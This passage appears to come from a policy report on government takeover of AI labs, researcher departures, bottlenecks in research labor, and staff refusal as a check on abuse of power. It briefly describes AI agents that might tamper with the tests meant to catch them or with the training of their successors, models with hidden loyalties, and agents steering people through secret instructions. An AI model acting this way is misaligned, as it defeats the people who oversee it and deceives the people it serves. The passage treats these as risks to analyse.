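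A value near 0.5 is a common assumption for research labor as a whole. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives labor and experiment compute similar weight, and Tadepalli uses 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. But labor in Tadepalli's equation includes AI's work. The right value for human researchers alone depends on how their work combines with AI's.

If AI multiplies what each person does, departures matter as much as they did before. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers may now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Losing 30 percent of them would still remove 30 percent of the labor, because the work AI did under their direction would also be lost. Output would fall by 16 percent, as it would have before AI.

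If AI works independently, losing researchers matters much less. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, and AI that does the work of another 400 without supervision. If 30 researchers leave, the lab keeps 470 of its 500 units of labor. With an exponent of 0.5, output falls by only 3 percent, close to the result for a = 0.1.

The labs look more like the first case for now. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude spends around 80 percent of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person to respond. As of December 2026, if a government took over a lab and 30 percent of the researchers left, the loss would probably be closer to 16 percent than to 3.5 percent.

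A lab that lost researchers might make up for some of the loss with compute. On Tadepalli's weights, a lab that lost 30 percent of its labor would need about 55 percent more compute for experiments to maintain its old speed. That would be very expensive, but a government that had taken over several labs could give one of them the others' chips.

### Why the model fails if a few people are bottlenecks

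Researchers are interchangeable in the model, so the predicted loss is the same whichever 30 percent leave. The model also allows more of one input to always make up for less of another. Neither assumption holds if the work can't proceed without a few particular people.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and its AI agents can run as many experiments as its chips allow, but only ten people can judge which results are good enough to build into the next model. If each of them can judge ten results a week, the lab can judge 100 a week. If six of them leave, it can judge only 40.

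The lab has lost 0.6 percent of its researchers and 60 percent of its output. With a = 0.1, the model would have predicted a loss of 0.06 percent, which is a thousand times too small. (All these figures are invented, and real bottlenecks are rarely so strict. An eleventh person could probably judge some results, only not as well.)

Automation can create bottlenecks like this. Readers discussing a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, considered a case where coding takes up half of a researcher's job. If nothing can substitute for the other half, even instant, free coding can only double what the researcher gets done. The researcher then spends all day on the part that AI can't do, and if that person quits, the lab loses twice as much work as it would have before.

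There is little evidence on whether labs are near this point. METR found no bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR was also asking whether progress could continue with the current staff in place. A lab with no bottleneck now could have a severe one within a week of losing the ten people with the best judgment.

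jhallard raises the possibility that "the last 50 people in the building" could keep enormous bargaining power indefinitely, and says nobody inside the labs knows whether this will happen. A group that small would be easy to pay. At $20 million a year each, the government could offer all 50 a fortune for $1 billion, which is little next to the cost of compute. But 50 people who know one another can also agree on a joint refusal over dinner, without the open letter that OpenAI's 700-odd signers needed. Automation could therefore make a mass walkout harmless and a small one disastrous.

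### What could go wrong with waiting

A government that waited until AI could do the research would need to know when that point had come, and the labs decide what to publish about their own automation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to Anthropic's private data but could only call it "plausible" that the company's models of July 2026 had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. Officials with less access could easily move too early and learn which people were essential only after they had left.

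Officials might also find it hard to wait. jhallard thinks political incentives favor acting now, and officials who believe that AI could decide a war will not want to leave it in private hands for another two years. By the time a company no longer needed its researchers, it would still have its executives and money, along with a more powerful AI, and it might be better able to resist the government than it is today.

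Researchers can also foresee that AI may reduce their bargaining power, which gives them a reason to use it while they have it, for example by demanding binding limits on what the company may do with its models. Some have already had a say in their labs' dealings with Washington. A threat to take over the labs in a few years could make staff more willing to organize now.

The government would also have to trust the AI doing the research. Pistillo and colleagues warn that companies can't guarantee that their agents pursue the intended goals. An agent with the wrong goals could tamper with the tests meant to catch it or with the training of the next model. Alignment researchers are best placed to notice this, and they may be among the first to leave. Their departure might hardly slow the lab, and the government could take that as a sign that nothing was wrong.

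### Staff refusal as a safeguard

Some people think the power to walk out is worth protecting for its own sake, although this report has so far treated departures as a problem for the government to reduce. Anyone who wants to seize or abuse power has traditionally needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the lawmakers out. They didn't, and many of their soldiers moved slowly. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote down martial law within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited the vote to the passive conduct of soldiers and police. The same lack of effort would frustrate a government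 trying to run a lab with unwilling researchers.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer has to persuade people to do it. They worry about systems built to obey one person, systems with loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a small group having sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. That group could be a government or the executives of an AI company.

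On this view, the people who build AI are unusually important because their refusal could stop a would-be dictator from getting systems that obey every order. Once AI can build its own successors, a leader would not need the researchers either. If a government waits to take over a lab until the researchers can't obstruct it, the researchers will also be unable to obstruct an abuse of power. That government might not plan any abuse, but a later one would inherit the lab.

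Staff's ability to refuse to help could weaken as a safeguard well before the last researcher leaves. They can refuse only if they know what they are helping with, and people now see very little of what AI agents do. Even highly principled staff may also approve things too readily, and could end up signing off on almost everything. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favor.

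### Whether staff should have a veto over an elected government

The obvious reply is that voters didn't choose the researchers and can't remove them. A few hundred people, many of them rich and most living around San Francisco, would be deciding what the government of 340 million people may do. They could block a coup, but they could just as easily block a reasonable defense program or a safety rule that would cost them money.

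Staff refusals have thwarted elected governments before. In March 1914, nearly 60 British cavalry officers at the Curragh camp in Ireland said they would rather be dismissed than help impose Irish self-government on Ulster. The war minister promised them in writing that they would not have to. The cabinet disowned the promise and the minister resigned, but the government could no longer count on the army to enforce a policy the House of Commons had voted for. The officers had done no more than threaten to leave their jobs, which a lab's researchers might also do.

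Defenders of the safeguard can answer that quitting is not a veto, because someone who resigns withdraws only their own labor and the government can hire someone else. That answer is good when there are thousands of possible replacements, but much weaker if 50 people can stop the work by leaving and all know it.

Being elected doesn't settle the matter either, since Yoon had been elected. The Korean soldiers helped the legislature do its job, whereas the Curragh officers obstructed a policy that the legislature supported. This suggests that researchers have a much better case for refusing an order that breaks the law or keeps Congress and the courts from acting than for refusing a lawful policy they dislike. But they might have to decide before any court had ruled, knowing only some of the facts.

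Besides relying on staff, Davidson and his co-authors want labs and governments to ban AI systems that are loyal to individuals, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the most powerful capabilities. A model could also refuse to help with a coup. These measures would leave ordinary policy to elected officials and would still work after most of the researchers had left. But someone has to build these refusals into the model, and whoever controls the lab could order them removed. Until outsiders can verify that the refusals are still in place, the public depends partly on the lab's remaining engineers to object to such an order.
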